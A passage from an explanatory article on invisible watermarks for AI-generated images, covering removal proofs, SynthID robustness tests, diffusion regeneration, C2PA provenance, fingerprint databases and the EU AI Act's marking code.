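The random walk only has to end at a good answer to the prompt, even if the result is not a copy of the original picture. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an essay, which the attacker can replace with a different one that would earn the same grade instead of rewording it. By this standard, the attack succeeds even if it turns the watermarked lighthouse into a different lighthouse under a different sky.

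The conclusion changes if the judge also requires the result to be a faithful copy. The walk can then visit only pictures close to the original, and its final position still depends on where it started. If the secret key determined the features that a faithful copy must keep, every picture the walk could reach would carry the mark. The proof would then fail at its last step, where the final picture becomes independent of the key.

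A watermark tied to certain features of an image could survive a change that no designer had foreseen, as long as the change preserved those features. Initial-noise watermarks come closest to this, because the noise shapes the image's composition. Gaussian Shading, one such watermark, stayed detectable after nearly every edit that Lee and Cho tried, although its designers had not trained it on any editor.

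However, the features that people want preserved may differ from those that the detector reads. A mirrored image of a lighthouse shows the same scene, but the starting noise recovered from it is in the wrong order. Gowal and colleagues point out that the original tests of Gaussian Shading left out rotations and flips. A designer using this approach no longer needs a complete list of edits, but does need to know what all faithful copies have in common and to have a detector that can read it in any position.

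This approach also limits which images can carry a mark. A company can choose the composition of a picture before generating it, but it cannot invisibly rearrange a finished photograph. A simple logo on a white background allows few choices of composition, even before it is generated.

### Security against a limited attacker

In October 2026, Lee and Chang proved that an initial-noise watermark can be secure against removal, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But the attacker in their proof faces three restrictions:

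- The attacker can change the picture's latent by no more than a fixed distance.
- The attacker can send the detector many test images, but must choose them all before seeing any answers.
- The attacker works directly on the latent, so tricks that exploit errors in the detector's inversion fall outside the proof.

The watermark stores its signal in the signs of the latent's values, then hides them with a secret rotation in a space of thousands of dimensions. Part of this rotation is the same for every picture, and the rest is new each time. An attacker who knew the hidden directions could flip the most vulnerable signs with small changes. Without that knowledge, a carefully aimed change has the same effect on the signal as random noise.

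Lee and Chang show that the attacker might at best work out which half of the dimensions belongs to which part of the rotation. Concentrating the whole change in one half makes it √2 times as strong in each dimension there, so for any distance r:

chance of removal by an attacker limited to r ≤ chance of removal by random noise of size √2 × r, plus a negligible amount

The theorem offers no protection against an attack if random noise of the same size would erase the mark. In the tests, noise of size 30 removed 8% of marks that carried no payload, and a targeted attack of the same size also removed 8%. With a 512-bit payload, the noise removed 17% and the attack removed 19%. The latent has 16,384 values and a typical total size of 128, so these changes were just under a quarter of its size. The watermark also survived regeneration at all three strengths tested.

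The attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* has no such distance limit. Two unrelated starting latents of this size are about 181 apart (√2 × 128), so a walk that ends at an unrelated picture has gone far beyond a change of size 30. Zhang and colleagues note that a watermark may withstand an attacker who has to stay within a fixed distance. The two results are therefore compatible, because a limit on what small changes can do does not stop an attacker from adding up any number of them.

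Ordinary edits can also fall outside the limit. Flipping a picture hardly affects what it shows, but it rearranges the latent so much that the original and flipped latents may be as far apart as those of unrelated pictures. The proof also does not cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the last answer. Lee and Chang think such an attacker could probably recover the fixed part of the rotation with enough queries, though limits on each account's queries to the detector would slow this down.

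### When a redrawn image still counts

Whether a watermark should survive a change depends on whether the result is still the same picture, and researchers define that differently. Gowal and colleagues include transformations that people judge to preserve the content and reasonable quality. Bistroń and Piotrowski regard a regenerated picture as a different image with the same meaning, even when it looks almost identical. The standard in *Watermarks in the Sand* does not require the result to show the same scene.

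Which changes a watermark should survive depends on its purpose. If a platform uses it to label AI-generated pictures, the mark should last as long as possible, because the label remains true even after another AI model redraws the whole image. A newspaper checking a portrait also needs to know whether someone later changed the face, which the mark cannot show even if it correctly shows that the picture came from a generator.

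Tracing a picture to a customer calls for more caution, because someone else may have edited it. Suppose a customer makes a picture of a lighthouse, and a stranger uses an editor to add a burning ship and a false caption. If the payload survives, it still identifies the customer. A more robust mark would make it more likely that the customer is blamed for the stranger's changes. An investigator should treat the payload as evidence that the picture is derived from one the customer made, and look for other evidence of who changed it.

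## SynthID and other systems in use

Most of the watermarks in these comparisons are research systems, but SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023, marks pictures that people generate every day. Gowal and colleagues report that Google had applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. A year later, Google's count, which includes partner companies' output, had passed 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

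### Google's own results

The published figures are for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, not the one in its own products. SynthID-O hides 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its detector found an average of 99.98% of watermarks across 30 common transformations applied at random strength, and 99.72% with every transformation at its most severe. Watermark Anything came second, with 90.6% and 83.4%. The table breaks down the results for the most severe transformations.

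| Change at its most severe | SynthID-O | Best of the other watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100% | 100% |
| Quality loss | 99.99% | 100% |
| Spatial changes | 99.97% | 76% |
| Several changes combined | 98% | 56% |

Changes to the image degraded the payload more than they degraded detection. Without error correction, the detector read 89% of the payload's 136 bits correctly after severe combined changes.

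None of the 30 transformations is regeneration with a diffusion model. Gowal and colleagues chose changes that anyone can make on a phone or in a social media app, such as rotations, photo filters and text overlays. AI editing is now about as easy to use, so by the same standard it probably belongs on the list. On regeneration, they report only that they tested SynthID against weak, off-the-shelf models such as autoencoders and made sure it withstood them, and they give no detection rates. Pixel Seal also did very well under routine changes, yet its marks rarely survived a diffusion pass, so we can't infer from the 99.98% how well SynthID's marks would survive one.

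Gowal and colleagues also describe how a detector of this kind should reach its decision. It compares a picture's score with the scores of n reference images that carry no mark:

p = (1 + number of unmarked reference images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A small p means that unmarked pictures rarely score as high as the one being tested. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a company that wants a false positive rate of one in a million needs about a million unmarked reference images. A second calculation compares the picture with marked reference images, and the detector can abstain if the two results are inconclusive. Abstaining is useful for regenerated pictures, whose scores may fall between those of marked and unmarked images.

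### A test from outside Google

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested SynthID in *MARKNULL*, a paper from Queen's University and the University of Waterloo in Canada that proposes new tools for removing watermarks. They generated 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, treated them in nine ways and used Google's Gemini assistant to check for the mark.

| Treatment | Pictures that lost the mark | Quality score (higher is better) |
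|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0% | 4.07 |
| Ordinary diffusion regeneration | 100% | 3.66 |
| Seven purpose-built removal methods | 100% each | 1.21 to 3.87 |

The autoencoder result is consistent with Google's claim. It is also a check on the method, since it shows that Gemini could still recognise the mark in altered pictures and was not answering "no" to everything.

Twenty pictures are few, but a result of 20 out of 20 is not empty. If one mark in seven survived diffusion regeneration, all 20 would still disappear about 5% of the time:

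(6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.046

The results are consistent with SynthID surviving in anywhere from zero to roughly 14% of similar pictures regenerated at the strength used, so they don't show that regeneration always removes it. The same 20 pictures went through all nine treatments, so the results don't amount to 180 independent trials. All 20 pictures came from one generator and one collection of prompts, and weaker regeneration might have left more watermarks intact.

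Gemini also gives an answer without a score, so nobody can tell whether a watermark was gone or had fallen just below the detection threshold. Its false positive rate is unknown. A test with a few hundred images, several regeneration strengths and a set of regenerated unwatermarked images would be much more conclusive.

SynthID may have failed because its training against regeneration included only weaker models. That would explain the result at least as well as its post-hoc design, which Cao and colleagues blame. Their own results make their explanation doubtful, because VINE also adds its watermark to finished pictures, although they class it differently. After ordinary diffusion regeneration, VINE's detector still read 92% of the bits correctly. Lu and colleagues had trained VINE with a diffusion editor.

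Google said it aimed to make attacks by outsiders too resource-intensive to run at scale. Cao and colleagues report that ordinary diffusion regeneration takes at most about a second per image. If their result holds for larger samples, SynthID does not yet meet that aim against regeneration.

### A public detector and more companies

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to anyone who signs in. The detector covers media from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple's models should follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

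For images, the detector gives one of two results. "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the picture. "Watermark not detected" doesn't rule out AI, because the picture may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy modification may have removed the watermark. Google cautions that no signal is completely robust and advises people to collect other evidence before deciding. The material Rijo examined gives no accuracy rates for the public detector.

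Because the public can now check images for the mark, someone trying to remove it can test whether an attempt has worked. The winners of Erasing the Invisible had this kind of feedback. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking, which slows such people down but doesn't stop them.

OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It had been attaching signed metadata to its images since 2024. OpenAI does not add SynthID to API images from some older models it plans to retire, including GPT Image 1, and coverage on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model.

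Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Meta had released several watermarking models but had no public verification service, and that Microsoft had published InvisMark as open software. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, used an older watermark based on the same kind of frequency transforms as DwtDct, which could not be detected after regeneration in W-Bench.

### When the editor adds its own mark

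Because more than one company uses SynthID, an image can still test positive after regeneration erases its original watermark. Suppose someone generates the lighthouse picture with Google's model and then asks ChatGPT to change the light to evening. The edit may erase Google's watermark, but ChatGPT adds its own, and the public detector recognises both. An open model on a home computer may erase the old watermark without adding a new one.

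| Starting picture | Redrawn by an editor that adds a mark | Redrawn by a model that adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, with a mark | Tests positive, even if the first mark is gone | Tests positive only if the first mark survives |
| Taken with a camera | Tests positive, although the scene is real | Tests negative, although AI redrew it |

Re-marking therefore repairs most of the accidental damage done by commercial editors, but none of the damage done by open models. The repair depends heavily on which models add a mark. For example, OpenAI does not mark API output from some of its older models, including GPT Image 1, one of the most disruptive editors in *One Prompt Is Enough*.

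A new mark also carries less information than the one it replaces. OpenAI warns that a detected signal shows only that one of its tools processed the picture, not whether the tool generated it or made a small edit. A press photograph that someone sharpened in ChatGPT could test positive just as an invented scene would. As more people edit real photographs with AI, a positive result will become a less reliable guide to whether the scene happened. Any payload identifying the first generator or its customer may also be lost.

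If the first mark survives, the picture carries two, and the second may weaken the first, as it did in the overwriting tests by Bulychev and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a detector can abstain when more than one payload matches, which they regard as a sign that someone has altered the picture.

### What can replace a lost mark

On 14 August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content while keeping the hidden one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). People can see the visible mark without a detector, so once it is removed, identifying the content as AI-generated depends more on the hidden mark and on three kinds of record outside the pixels.

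The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains an open standard for attaching a picture's history to its file as signed metadata. The generator records which tool made the picture and when, then signs the record cryptographically, so anyone can check who issued it and whether someone has changed it. A signed record can hold far more detail than a watermark and is much harder to forge.

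A signed provenance record is stored alongside the picture, so an upload or a screenshot can strip it. Regeneration is a greater problem because the model creates a new image from the pixel values alone, without the record. An old signature copied onto the new file would fail the check, since the pixels no longer match. An editor that follows the standard can keep the old record and add a signed entry for its own change, but developers of programs for removing marks have no reason to include this feature.

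C2PA also allows a watermark or fingerprint to point to a stored copy of the record, so the metadata can be recovered after a platform strips it. If regeneration erases the watermark, only the fingerprint can still locate the record.

**Fingerprint databases.** A search for matching fingerprints suits regeneration fairly well, since a copy that looks the same should have a similar numerical summary, and nothing in the picture needs to survive except its appearance. But the copy's fingerprint will have moved a little, so the search has to accept looser matches. With N stored pictures and a chance q that any one of them matches an unrelated picture by accident:

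chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If the probability q of an accidental match with any one picture in a database is one in a trillion, about 1% of searches of ten billion pictures give a false match. With 180 billion pictures, about 16% do. If allowing for regenerated copies makes accidental matches ten times as common, these rates rise to about 10% and 83%. These values of q are illustrative.

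Gowal and colleagues suggest defending against forged watermarks by requiring both the right payload and a matching fingerprint. This makes regenerated images harder to detect, because an image fails the check if it loses either one. Accepting either signal detects more regenerated images but also produces more false positives. No fingerprint database covers images that people make with an open model on their own computers.

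**Records kept by the creator.** Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, rely on the creator's own archive and hide nothing in the picture. The creator's identity fixes the starting noise:

starting noise = G(f(identity, prompt, settings, r))

- f is a public scrambling function, whose output nobody can steer towards a chosen value.
- r is a random number that lets the creator make many different pictures from one prompt.
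- G turns the output of f into noise for the diffusion model.

In a dispute, the creator gives an adjudicator the prompt, the settings and r. The adjudicator rebuilds the original picture, compares its latent with that of the disputed one and estimates the chance that a picture from unrelated noise would be as similar. Lee and colleagues report that, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, this chance can be as low as 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, after JPEG compression, geometric changes and regeneration. The creator can also tell the adjudicator how to line the two pictures up, which avoids the problems that rotation and cropping cause for many watermark detectors.

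Nobody can check a quadrillion pictures, so the figure comes from a curve fitted to a much smaller sample and is accurate only if rare similarities follow that curve. The comparison also needs the same version of the generator, possibly years later. More importantly, the method only helps a creator who comes forward. Someone who passes off a generated picture as a photograph will not produce the record, and a platform can't use the method to scan pictures of unknown origin.

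### The EU rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the questions and answers in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

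The voluntary code of the same name, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted as independent experts, offers companies one way to comply. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as adequate. The European Commission reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, and OpenAI is among the signatories. Companies that don't sign have to prove to national authorities that their own measures are good enough.

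Signatories generally have to mark images in two layers, with signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. Fingerprinting is optional and doesn't suffice alone. Signatories must also offer a detector, which must be free in most cases and open to the public if the public may see the images. If they replace the detector, the new one must still find marks made before the change.

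The code's robustness commitments are weaker for regeneration than for typical processing. Signatories "will ensure" that their marks withstand typical processing, including compression, noise, filtering, screenshots, mirroring, cropping, rotation, and printing and scanning. For regeneration, copying and deliberate removal, they will ensure only that they assess how well the marks hold up. A company that tests diffusion regeneration and documents that its mark fails has arguably met this commitment. The same measure begins with a broader commitment to maintain performance under attack, but only as far as technically feasible.

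The code leaves open whether ordinary AI editing counts as a typical operation or as malicious behaviour. It lists regeneration under malicious behaviour, but someone who asks a model to give a photo evening light means no harm. The typical operations include noise removal and upscaling, which people now often do with generative models, so a regulator could count some AI edits as typical.

The code also sets no minimum detection rate. Until the EU endorses common benchmarks, companies test against their own, and they may judge the layers together rather than separately. This helps little against regeneration, which can remove the watermark and the metadata at once. The law firm Slaughter and May says the code gives limited comfort about how transparency will hold up across a fragmented online environment.

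Signatories must make best efforts to keep metadata on the pictures that users feed into their systems, but the code contains no matching duty for hidden watermarks. An image editor may therefore erase another company's watermark, provided that it marks its own output. One reason for the missing duty is that an editor can't tell whether a picture carries another company's watermark without access to that company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the picture that identifies the right detector. An editor could then check for a watermark before it redraws a picture and record what it finds in the new picture's metadata.
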